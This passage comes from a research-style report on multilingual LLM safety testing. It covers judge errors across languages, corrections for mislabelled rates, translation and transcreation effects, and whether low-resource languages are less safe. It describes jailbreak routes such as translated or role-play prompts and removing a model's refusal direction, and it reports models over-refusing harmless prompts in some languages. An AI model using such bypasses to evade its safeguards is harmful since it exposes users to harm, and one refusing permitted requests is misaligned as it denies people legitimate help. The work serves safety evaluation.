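In the joint exercise, models often answered in a different language from the prompt. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu score mostly measures English answers.

As with GPT-4o in Toki Pona, models sometimes passed because they misunderstood the prompt. One French prompt told the model never to discuss space travel, then asked it to decode a message about the moon landing. The model passed because it wrongly decoded the message as a question about the world's largest country. The Telugu annotator marked many answers as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the question.

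Length limits can lower harm scores outside English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) capped answers at 768 tokens. The same text takes more tokens in many other scripts than in English, so the cap cut off more answers in other languages. An answer that stops early contains less harmful detail and gets a lower harm score. The cap should have little effect on refusal rates, because models usually refuse in the first few sentences.

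### What judges miss

In the joint exercise, the judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. They disagreed on no more than 5% in the other four languages, which include Kiswahili, so a language's resource level did not reliably predict how well the judge would do.

The judge and human annotators disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then provided harmful content. For example, when a user asked about DNA-testing a named person's hair, the model gave practical advice and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to endorse the idea.

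Japan's institute published a full breakdown for 400 prompts.

| Japanese answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers the judge marked unacceptable | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals, according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Of these, the judge caught | 67 | 150 |

The judge rated 10% of Model 1's answers and 3% of Model 2's as unacceptable, while human annotators rated 20% and 7.5% that way.

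The judge missed more refusals (159) than unacceptable answers (59). The Farsi annotator noticed that the judge recognised refusals only at the start of an answer. Models often refuse indirectly in Farsi and Japanese, where a flat refusal can seem rude. In Kiswahili, however, the judge counted more refusals than people did. Zhou and colleagues' judges matched human refusal labels about 98% of the time on prompts in English, Chinese and Spanish, but the joint exercise suggests that agreement would not be this high in every language.

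Even the human labels are imperfect. Several languages had only one annotator. Korean had four, who often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they looked again. The annotators could also see the judge's label, which may have influenced them, so people could disagree with the judge more often than the results show.

Testers can't rely on one good judge for every language. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared judges in four languages and found that the best one in one language was not always the best in another. A judge's general knowledge in a language didn't predict how well it judged safety in that language. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges matched human labels more than 85% of the time in most languages but did notably worse in Igbo. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that agreement between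 judges also depended on the question. They agreed fairly well on refusals in the violence category but much less on safety or cultural sensitivity.

In a pilot, Zhou and colleagues had two judges label the same answers from Gemini. One marked 6.4% of them unsafe and the other 17.4%. But their estimates of the effect of translating part of a request from English into Chinese were close, at 11.5 and 9.9 points. Differences between languages are therefore more trustworthy than absolute rates, if the judge makes similar mistakes in both languages.

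### The arithmetic of judge error

Two numbers describe how accurate a judge is. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that it marks unsafe. Its specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves unmarked. The rate that it reports is:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose that exactly 10% of a model's answers are unsafe in both English and another language, L. (The numbers are invented.)

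| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Unsafe answers caught | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.95 | 0.98 | 9.5% | 1.8% | 11.3% |
| L | 0.70 | 0.90 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 16.0% |

The judge creates a 4.7-point gap where none exists. It misses more unsafe answers in L but still reports a higher rate there, because safe answers are nine times as common as unsafe ones and it wrongly flags a tenth of them. The Japanese judge, by contrast, reported rates that were too low, because it raised no false alarms and missed 59 of the two models' 111 unacceptable answers.

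Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It solves the equation above for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For English, this gives (0.113 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.093 ÷ 0.93 = 10%. For L, it gives (0.16 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.06 ÷ 0.60 = 10%. The tester has to measure the judge's accuracy separately in each language. Correcting L's result with the English values would give 15%, and the false gap would remain.

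To measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to label some of the answers it has labelled, including enough unsafe answers to estimate sensitivity and enough safe ones to estimate specificity. With too few, the correction can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to product recommendations. One specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

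The correction also magnifies any error in these estimates, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.93 in English but only 0.60 in L. Using a weak judge can therefore give a worse estimate than using the human labels alone. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative, PPI++, which starts from the unsafe rate in the human labels and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rate on the whole test and its rate on the human-labelled sample. The adjustment shrinks when the judge is less informative.

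The table below applies the standard variance formulas to the invented judge. It shows how many randomly chosen answers people would need to label to estimate the 10% rate to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, if the judge had labelled a very large number of answers.

| Human labels needed | English | L |
|---|---|---|
| People only, no judge | about 380 | about 380 |
| Judge with the 1978 correction | about 110 | about 1,200 |
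| Judge with PPI++ | about 85 | about 290 |

The judge saves most of the human work in English, but in language L the 1978 correction triples the human work. PPI++ still saves some of it in L, but needs new human labels for every model tested.

A tester can reuse the 1978 correction for another model only if the judge's error rates stay the same. In the Japanese data, the judge caught 51% of one model's unacceptable answers and 37% of the other's, but the second model gave only 30 unacceptable answers, so the difference could be chance. The correction also goes wrong if people label a convenient sample in which the judge makes unusually few or many mistakes, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out.

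### Which part of a request is translated

Bilingual users may write only part of a prompt in another language, and translators often leave some terms in English. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it matters which part is translated. They split each of 190 harmful prompts into a request, such as "write a script", and an operation, which describes what the script should do. They put each part in English, Chinese or Spanish and kept the connecting words in English, which made nine versions of each prompt.

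The table shows each model's refusal rate when only the request part was in the other language, minus its refusal rate when only the operation part was, in percentage points.

| Model | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.3 | +5.3 |
| DeepSeek | +5.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.5 | +1.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | +13.7 | +2.6 |

Only Mistral's Spanish result remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and Zhou and colleagues added Mistral after seeing the results for Gemini and DeepSeek. But the effect is large, and was almost as large (12.1 points) with a different judge.

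Mistral gave unsafe answers to 11.1% of the prompts when both parts were in English and 11.6% when only the request part was in Spanish. The rate was 22.6% when only the operation part was in Spanish and 21.6% when both were. So Mistral's safety in these tests seems to have depended on the operation part, which contains the harmful content, being in English. That part is also longer, so the amount of Spanish text could explain some of the effect.

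If other models behave like Mistral, a translator's habits could change a safety score. Translators in the joint exercise had to leave technical terms in English unless they were sure of the official translation. In a harmful request, these terms often describe the harm, so the rule may have made some models look safer than they would have with fully translated prompts.

### Separating language from setting

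A translated prompt usually keeps its original setting, which is often American, but a Korean user is more likely to ask about a Korean agency or military base. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) varied language and setting separately. The researchers, from the American company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, assembled 1,235 harmful requests about national security and public safety, written with jailbreak tactics such as role-play.

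Of these requests, 670 mention specific people, places or institutions. Native Korean speakers helped turn each one into four versions, with an American and a Korean setting in both English and Korean. Rewriting a request for another culture is called transcreation. The other 565 requests needed only a Korean translation.

Each request comes with up to seven yes/no questions about harmful content in the answer, weighted from 1 to 3 by severity. Three judge models vote on each question. An answer's risk score is the weighted percentage of questions answered "yes", and a safe refusal scores 0.

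Across 14 models, switching from English to Korean lowered the average risk score by about 10 points, and switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. This is the opposite of what most translation studies find. For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, the language made significantly less difference when the setting was Korean, so the two effects can't simply be added together.

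The wording of the prompts explains much of this. Their writers had refined them on American models, and the jailbreak wording may be less effective in translation. When Lee, Maurya and colleagues removed that wording and sent short, direct requests, the average difference between the languages fell to about 1 point. Five closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, still complied less often in Korean, by an average of 4.5 points. But five open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4, complied more often, by 6 points. With the jailbreak wording, the open models' risk scores had been 13.7 points lower in Korean.

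Al Sahili and colleagues found a similar reversal with Llama-3.1-8B. In most of the 11 languages they tested, it refused direct harmful requests less often than in English, but in several it refused jailbreak prompts more often. So a claim that a model is safer in one language than another needs to specify the kind of prompt.

Risk scores were lower in Korean, but some models also refused harmless requests up to twice as often. Judge error seems unlikely to explain the Korean result, since human labels on a subset of the answers showed a difference in the same direction. The choice of judges still mattered, because the three-judge panel that best matched human labels on the original English prompts had an F1 score of 0.88 there and only 0.75 on the fully Korean versions. The researchers instead chose a panel that scored at least 0.78 on all four versions.

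In two other Korean test sets, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, culturally adapted prompts instead succeeded more often than generic ones. Lee, Maurya and colleagues suggest this is because KSAFE-MM includes images and new requests about sensitive Korean topics, and CAGE uses prompts written by a language model. *ROK-FORTRESS* keeps the intent of each request and changes only its details. So adapting a test to a culture can raise or lower the measured risk, depending on what changes.

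### Better translation, local authors and repeated runs

Better machine translation is the cheapest remedy. Al Sahili and colleagues had a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) write three sets of translation instructions, and they tried each with five translation models on 70 Thai items. They chose GPT-5-mini, with instructions that stressed keeping the original intent, to translate seven English test sets into 11 languages, at a projected cost of about $97. For two of the test sets, software checked the format of each translation, and GPT-4o translated the failures again from the English original. Afterward, 6,816 of 6,820 translations passed.

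But a correctly formatted file can still contain a bad translation. A further check found that 1.2% of all items were still in English. Another model labelled each prompt without seeing its other versions. Of the prompts it called harmful in English, it called 6.7% harmless in translation. Some of these changes must be the model's own mistakes, since it mislabelled 11% of the prompts even in English. Al Sahili and colleagues plan to have bilingual people check a sample but have not yet reported results.

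Testers can also check whether the language a judge reads affects its verdicts. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) translated every answer into English and had it judged again, and on average the results hardly changed. This check is useful when the judge is weak in the original language, although the translation may itself tidy up a garbled answer or lose a threat.

Transcreation requires much more work. For *ROK-FORTRESS*, contributors identified each local reference, translated the prompt, replaced the American references with Korean equivalents, and translated the result back into English to check it. They could not use AI tools to write the prompts. Even then, a tester who compares only the original English version with the fully Korean one can't tell how much of the difference comes from the language and how much from the setting. The two intermediate versions allow the tester to separate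 these effects.

Native speakers can instead write prompts from scratch, which avoids translation errors and can capture how people write to a chat model. The Farsi prompts in the joint exercise were formal, although people may well chat with a model informally. But a native prompt has no English counterpart, so the tester can't calculate a conditional bypass rate or rule out that the prompts in one language were harder. Translated prompts are therefore better for comparing languages, even though native prompts are better for estimating the risk to local users.

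Repeated runs show how much of a gap between languages could be due to randomness in the model's answers. The joint exercise reported results from a single run per language, after finding that three runs in English and two in Japanese were consistent enough. More runs would not expose a mistranslated prompt or a biased judge, because the same error would recur in each run.

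## Whether low-resource languages are systematically less safe

Many researchers regard low-resource languages as a general weakness of chat models. Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and describe a consistent body of work showing that safety vulnerabilities "increase significantly" in these languages. If this pattern holds generally, developers can use a language's share of web text to guess where a model will fail; otherwise, they have to test each model in each language.

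For low-resource languages to be systematically less safe, the same languages would have to be less safe across different models, kinds of harm and test sets. They would also have to remain less safe after testers exclude mistranslated requests and those the model misunderstood. Most studies check only one or two of these conditions. Two studies from 2026 check several, and they seem at first to disagree.

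### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, by Max Zhang, Ameen Patel and colleagues at Stanford University, tests closed models on the 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages. The researchers sent each prompt in each language ten times to each of 61 configurations, where a configuration is one model with one setting for how random its answers are. This produced about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged the responses, and two of the researchers agreed with its safe and unsafe labels on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300.

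They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the models are the students, the harmful prompts are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability of a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when x is 0 and approaches 100% as x grows.

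| Term | Varies by | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | model | how safe the model is in English |
| δ | model and language | how much safer (or, if negative, less safe) the model is in this language |
| β | prompt | how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
| γ | language | how much harder the language makes every prompt, for every model |
| τ | prompt and language | how much harder this prompt is in this language, for every model |
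| α | prompt | how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

If low-resource languages were systematically less safe, they would have a high γ, the term that applies to all models and prompts. Weaknesses limited to particular models would appear in δ, and those limited to particular prompts would appear in τ. All three terms are zero for English by definition.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that α = 1, θ = 1, δ = 0 and β = −1. In English, the probability of a safe answer is σ(1 − (−1)) = σ(2), or 88%. In another language, L, let γ = 0.3 for the effect of L in general and τ = 0.7 for the effect specific to this prompt in L. The probability falls to σ(1 − (−1 + 0.3 + 0.7)) = σ(1), or 73%. The unsafe-response rate more than doubles, from 12% to 27%, mostly because of the prompt-specific effect.

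The same shift in difficulty can look much smaller on another prompt. With α = 2.72, the average in the study, the unsafe-response rate would rise from 0.4% to 6.2%, an increase of about 6 percentage points instead of 15.

The answers alone can't separate γ from τ, because adding 1 to a language's γ and subtracting 1 from every τ in that language would leave the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed to behave alike in all ten languages and held their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other prompts have a τ near zero.

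In tests on simulated data, the method for choosing anchors worked well when some prompts were harder outside English and equally many were easier. When half the prompts were harder and none were easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were prompts that should not have been anchors, which is worse than picking at random. The method is therefore least reliable when a language makes many prompts harder and few easier, which is one form a systematic weakness could take.

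### When English is the least safe language

In 22 of the 61 configurations, the unsafe-response rate was highest in English. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all 4 of DeepSeek's chat model and 2 of Claude's 5. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which fits the usual expectation that models are less safe in low-resource languages.

The 61 configurations come from only 16 base models, each run at up to four randomness settings, and the settings made little difference. Estimates of θ differed by an average of 0.04 between two settings of the same model, compared with 0.47 between different models with similar unsafe-response rates. With only one configuration counted per base model, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16.

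If all ten languages were equally safe, English would be the worst for one or two of the 16 by chance. It was the worst for six, but four of the base models are versions of Grok, so they aren't independent evidence. DeepSeek's margin may also be tiny, because its unsafe-response rate was about 3% overall, or roughly 9 of 315 prompts in each language.

For Grok, the difference is large. The table covers all its configurations in English and the three low-resource languages in the study.

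| Grok | English | Javanese | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-response rate | 22.0% | 15.4% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Answers that showed incomprehension | 0.6% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Unsafe-response rate without those answers | 22.3% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 12.5% |

The difference comes mainly from the versions of Grok that answer without reasoning first. Their unsafe-response rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. For the versions that reason first, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%.

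The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to count answers with signs that Grok had not understood the language, such as a request for a translation. Excluding those answers changed the rates by less than a point. But the check counted every refusal as a sign of understanding, so a model would pass even if it refused because it recognised one alarming word or because it refused anything strange. The Toki Pona experiment was much stricter because it tested whether the model had identified the task.

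The researchers also read 300 pairs of answers from the configurations that did worst in English. The English answers complied in detail and those in low-resource languages were short refusals. The labels were therefore right, but this doesn't show why the models refused.

The reversal also appeared on XSafety, a larger test set whose creators used Google Translate. The researchers took 3,080 of its prompts in ten languages, four of them also in MultiJail, and collected one answer per prompt. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53 because technical errors had ruled out eight Gemini configurations. Eight Grok configurations had dropped out of the group that did worst in English and eight GPT configurations had joined it, so at most 14 did worst in English on both test sets.

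The reversal is therefore not specific to MultiJail, but which models show it depends partly on the test set. Most of the models were also cheaper, faster versions, such as GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so the results may not hold for their developers' strongest models.

### Prompts that are harder in one language

Of the 275 prompts that were not anchors, 44% were harder to answer safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. The share was 17–27% in the other seven languages, including Bengali, which is also low-resource. Even in Javanese and Swahili, most prompts were no harder to answer safely than in English.

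τ was only weakly related to the kind of harm. Models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others, although the evidence for this was weaker on XSafety. The prompts with the highest τ were more often about theft, property crime and weapons than about discrimination. But language and harm category together explained only 8.2% of the variation in τ, and the rest was specific to individual prompts. A tester who finds one weapons prompt with a high τ in Swahili therefore can't conclude that weapons prompts in Swahili generally have a high τ.

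A question about stealing a car had the highest τ of any prompt in both Swahili and Javanese. In Swahili, the next highest was about a biological agent, and in Javanese the next two were about insider trading and arson. The car question was also among the 15 most extreme cases in Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese and Italian.

The car theft question uses an English slang term, and a native speaker found that the Bengali version asked how to warm up a car. Only 43% of models' answers to it counted as safe, but we can infer little from this about how they would respond to a real question about car theft in Bengali. Another Bengali translation changed illegal drugs to medicines, and a Chinese one changed a question about spiking someone's drink to one about secretly drinking it.

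These errors are surprising because native speakers translated MultiJail. Other native speakers rated all 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, judging 4% poor or unintelligible and finding noticeable problems in another 7%. Six severe mistranslations were among the prompts with the most extreme values of τ, compared with about two expected by chance. Across all prompts, however, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

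No human rated the translations into Javanese and Swahili, the two languages where the largest share of prompts was harder. The researchers relied instead on automatic quality scores. These scores correlated only weakly with native speakers' ratings where both existed (0.29 in Bengali and 0.09 in Chinese). Three judge models labelling the same answers also disagreed more often in Javanese (16%) than in English (9.5%). Some of the apparent difficulty of Javanese could therefore come from the test rather than the models.

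Even a correct translation can weaken a prompt. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or to American Social Security numbers. Five of these seemed less threatening or less specific in the speakers' own culture, or had a different tone.

MultiJail's English prompts have faults too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to prevent criminals from using the user's credit card. Refusing that question still counts as a safe answer, so a model that refuses more indiscriminately in one language will look safer in that language.

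### Predicting an untested language

Zhang and colleagues also left out one language at a time, fitted the formula to the other nine and predicted which answers in the omitted language would be safe. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe answer gets a higher predicted chance of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. The average AUC was 0.875, with a range of 0.765 to 0.910 across languages. Chance would give 0.5, and using only each model's overall safety rate gave 0.701.

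The formula has no specific information about a language that wasn't in the data used to fit it, so these predictions depend on the model's general safety and the prompt's difficulty. Leaving τ out of the formula gave the same 0.875. Models that are safer than others, and prompts that are harder, tend to remain so in a new language.

But AUC measures only whether the order is right. If a model's unsafe-response rate rose from 5% in English to 25% in the missing language, the AUC could still be 0.875 as long as the harder prompts failed first. So a developer can't use this result to conclude that an English refusal rate carries over within a stated margin.

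Predicting from each prompt's average safety rate in the other nine languages would be much simpler and might work as well, but the researchers did not try it. The baselines that depended on language had no data for the missing language, so they could only score 0.5.

When a random fifth of the answers was left out instead, so that the formula had seen part of every language, the AUC rose to 0.939 with τ and 0.887 without it. Even partial testing in a language reveals problem prompts that results from other languages do not.

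### Ten models in 79 languages

The Stanford study includes only three low-resource languages, each with at least tens of millions of speakers. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) covers English and 78 low-resource languages. The conditional bypass rate, the share of requests answered safely in English that got unsafe answers after translation, averaged between 21.9% and 44.4%, depending on the model.

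The best evidence for a systematic weakness is that the risk was highest in certain language families, and these were broadly the same across models. But Migone found that this pattern was confounded with degenerate translation, where translation software produces broken output in some languages. If the families with the most unsafe answers also have the worst translations, the shared weakness may come from the translation software rather than the models.

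Models also differed in which languages were weak, and those differences remained significant after every control that Migone applied. This is the study's firmest result, and it counts against a systematic weakness, which would require models to be weak in the same languages.

Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) appears to describe an earlier analysis of the same experiment. Welo Data, which sells AI evaluations, used commercial machine translation and an automated judge to test ten models in 78 low-resource languages. It collected more than 210,000 answers, or about 266 per model in each language. Unsafe-response rates rose by 20–25 percentage points in the worst-affected group of models and by less than 6 points in a group that was already unsafe in English.

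The odds of an unsafe answer were 60–90% higher for Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages, mostly spoken in Africa, than for low-resource Indo-European ones. If 20% of answers in the Indo-European languages were unsafe, about 29–32% would be unsafe in the other two groups. A language's usual word order made no meaningful difference. Welo Data attributes the pattern to differences in available text, but those differences would also affect the quality of the translations.

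Welo Data has since published a leaderboard on which all nine models are less safe outside English. It chose the 50 prompts to maximise the gap between English and low-resource languages, and it prioritised languages with the largest gaps when picking the 35 low-resource ones. This selection may be good for finding failures, but it can't show how common they are.

### What a conditional bypass rate leaves out

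Migone's conditional bypass rate can be high even when there is no difference between the languages, so it doesn't isolate the effect of translation.

Suppose that a model gives unsafe answers to 20% of requests in English and 20% in L, and that failing in one language makes a request no more likely to fail in the other. (The numbers are invented.) Out of 100 requests, we would expect:

| | Unsafe in L | Safe in L | Total |
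|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Safe in English | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The conditional bypass rate is 16/80 = 20%, although the model is exactly as safe in L as in English. If the same 20 requests failed in both languages, the rate would be 0%.

Comparing the conditional rate with the model's unsafe-response rate in English is still informative. Some requests are harder in any language, so failures usually overlap at least as much as chance would predict. When they do, the conditional rate can't be higher than the overall unsafe-response rate in L, so a conditional rate above the English unsafe-response rate is evidence of a real gap.

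By this test, Migone's 21.9% shows a gap if that model gave unsafe answers to fewer than 21.9% of requests in English. Welo Data's increases suggest that most of the ten models have a gap, but the conditional rates alone don't show how large it is. A model that is about equally unsafe in every language could have a high conditional rate and almost no gap.

The conditional rate is even less suitable for ranking models, because each model gets its own set of requests. Consider 60 easy requests and 40 hard ones:

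| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | all 100 | the 60 easy ones |
| Of those, unsafe in L | 3 easy, 20 hard | 6 easy |
| Conditional rate on its own set | 23% | 10% |
| Conditional rate on the 60 both answered safely | 5% | 10% |

Model B scores better than Model A on the usual measure because the measure excludes the hard requests, which B answered unsafely in English. Model A is better on the requests that both models answered safely in English. Migone compared three ways of applying this condition, all meant to estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method, even though their answers stayed the same. Buyers shouldn't use such a ranking to choose between models.

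### Small open models and everything else

The evidence that low-resource languages are generally less safe is strongest for small open models. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of 572 harmful prompts in Yoruba, and Qwen2.5-7B complied with 74.9%. Aziz and colleagues similarly found that other small models refused less often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

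*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) sorted 18 languages into four resource tiers and found a sharp change in safety between the second and third tiers in every model tested. This would make sense if refusals depend on a model having a minimum level of skill in the language.

However, compliance in Yoruba may not mean useful help. An automated classifier assessed English translations of the Yoruba answers. In Dahir's Somali test, the same Llama model stopped refusing but mostly wrote answers too unclear to count as harmful. If the classifier counted such answers as compliance, the two results could largely agree.

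*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models, including some designed for African languages, on 400 English prompts and their translations into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. People labelled the prompts and answers for harm, helpfulness and comprehension. Most models refused less and gave more unsafe answers in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin than in English. In Yoruba, unsafe answers were limited mainly by the models' poor comprehension, not their safety training. In Nigerian Pidgin, which is closer to English, requests involving cultural stereotypes were the most likely to get past the models' safeguards.

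Poor translation can also make a language look safer than it is. Marx and Dunaiski compared automated multi-turn attacks with attacks by people. People's success rate was 20 points higher in Afrikaans, about 12 points higher in isiXhosa and isiZulu, and 1 point higher in Kiswahili. They attribute the increases to better language, although people may also have adapted their approach in ways the automated attacks did not. Either way, machine-translated tests may underestimate what a fluent speaker could get from a model.

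Resource level is a much less reliable guide to safety among larger and newer open models. Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight open models on direct requests from HarmBench in 60 languages and on prompts from WildGuard, which often use adversarial framing, in 44 languages.

| Unsafe-response rate | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
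| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% |

Olmo and the Swiss model Apertus were less safe in nearly every language other than English on both prompt sets, while Llama was less safe in English on both. Gemma was less safe in English on one set and in translation on the other, so whether it was safer in English depended on the prompts. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, was safe in every language on both sets, but it refused 32% of the harmless requests modelled on HarmBench and 45% of those modelled on WildGuard.

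Over-refusal can also be the main problem outside English. One of the two models that Al Sahili and colleagues tested refused harmful prompts about equally often in all 12 languages. But it refused 6.4% of harmless prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in each of the other languages. Testing the model only on harmful prompts would have missed this difference.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models from 0 to 1 on how safely they answered 670 prompts in English and 670 in each of three other languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 in English and across all four languages. The other twelve scored an average of 0.03 lower across all four languages than in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across all four languages. Since English prompts were a quarter of the total, the model must have averaged about 0.49 in the other three languages.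 Two DeepSeek models and GPT-4o scored slightly higher across all four languages than in English.

Those two models' perfect scores in every language are good news, but they also mean the test was too easy to reveal any difference between languages for them. Harder prompts or longer conversations might still reveal one.

### What kind of blind spot this is

A model's skill in a language probably explains part of the pattern. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) compared several models in ten languages and found a rank correlation of −0.70 between a model's general accuracy and its unsafe-response rate in a language. The correlation also reflects differences between models, since a weak model may be both less accurate and less safe in every language. English was the safest language for the open models, but Claude Sonnet was an important exception. English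 was one of its least safe languages, even though it is presumably very proficient in English.

A small open model may be less safe in a low-resource language, so low resource level is a reasonable warning sign, though the failures may turn out to be gibberish. For a stronger model, it is weak evidence. The model may be less safe in Swahili than in English, equally safe, or safer, and its developer's other test results may not show which. DeepSeek's 50-language test of R1 also showed no general gap, as the model's average was about the same as in Chinese and English.

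None of this shows that strong models are safe in the languages with the least text. The Stanford study didn't test languages such as Hmong or Guarani, and Migone's results could reflect the model's weakness in such languages, the translator's, or both. The question remains open for hundreds of languages. Answering it would require prompts written or checked by fluent speakers, and a direct test of whether the model understood them.

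The Stanford study did find a clear difference in consistency between resource levels. When Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt ten times, models were more likely to mix safe and unsafe answers in low-resource languages, and least likely in English. Suppose a model answers a prompt unsafely 30% of the time. A tester who runs it once has a 70% chance of seeing a safe answer, while a user who generates ten answers has a 97% chance of getting at least one unsafe one. Testing each prompt once will therefore miss more failures in Javanese than in English, even if both languages have the same average unsafe-response rate.

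## Why a model complies in one language with what it refuses in another

A model that refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Khmer may have failed to recognise the harm in Khmer, or may have recognised it but not acted on it. Recognising harm here means only that the model's internal state differs systematically between harmful and harmless requests. The answers look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from the model's internals.

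The remedy depends on why the model complies. A model that can't distinguish harmful from harmless requests in Khmer needs to learn more, while one that already can might need only a small adjustment.

### How to find and test a refusal direction

As a chat model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. To find a refusal direction, a researcher picks a layer and records the activation at the end of each prompt. The researcher then averages the activations for harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracts one average from the other:

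d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Dividing d by its length gives the direction v. A prompt with activation h gets the score s = h · v, computed by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the harmful average were (5, 3) and the harmless average were (1, 0). Then d = (4, 3), which has length 5, so v = (0.8, 0.6). The harmful average would score 5.8 and the harmless average 0.8. A new prompt with activation (4, 2) would score 4.4, which is closer to the harmful average's score.

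A high score could be a mere by-product of harmful wording, with no influence on the answer. Researchers test for influence by changing the activation while the model runs:

- **Removing the direction:** h becomes h − s·v. The prompt above becomes (0.48, −0.64), which scores 0.
- **Adding the direction:** h becomes h + λ·v, where λ sets the strength. With λ = 2, the prompt becomes (5.6, 3.2), which scores 6.4.

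*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that, in English, removing one direction from a model's activations stopped it from refusing, and adding that direction made it refuse harmless prompts. The first result shows that the model's refusals depended on the direction, and the second shows that the direction can cause refusals.

### Using one language's direction in another

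In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues tested the effect of removing a model's refusal direction in 14 languages. Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance with harmful prompts in the other languages. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had a similar effect, and compliance generally approached or exceeded 90%. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel, so these models seem to use much the same mechanism to refuse in many languages.

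Yoruba was the exception. Gemma-2-9B complied with about 57% of harmful Yoruba prompts before any intervention. Removing the English direction raised compliance to 87%, and adding it lowered compliance only to 28%, compared with 0% in most other languages.

Wang and colleagues attribute failures outside English to poor recognition of harm, because harmful and harmless prompts form less distinct clusters in other languages, but their own figures fit this explanation badly. Their separation score is higher when prompts sit closer to their own group than to the other. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. But the model complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German, where the separation was worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba score is misleadingly high because the harmful prompts form a compact cluster.

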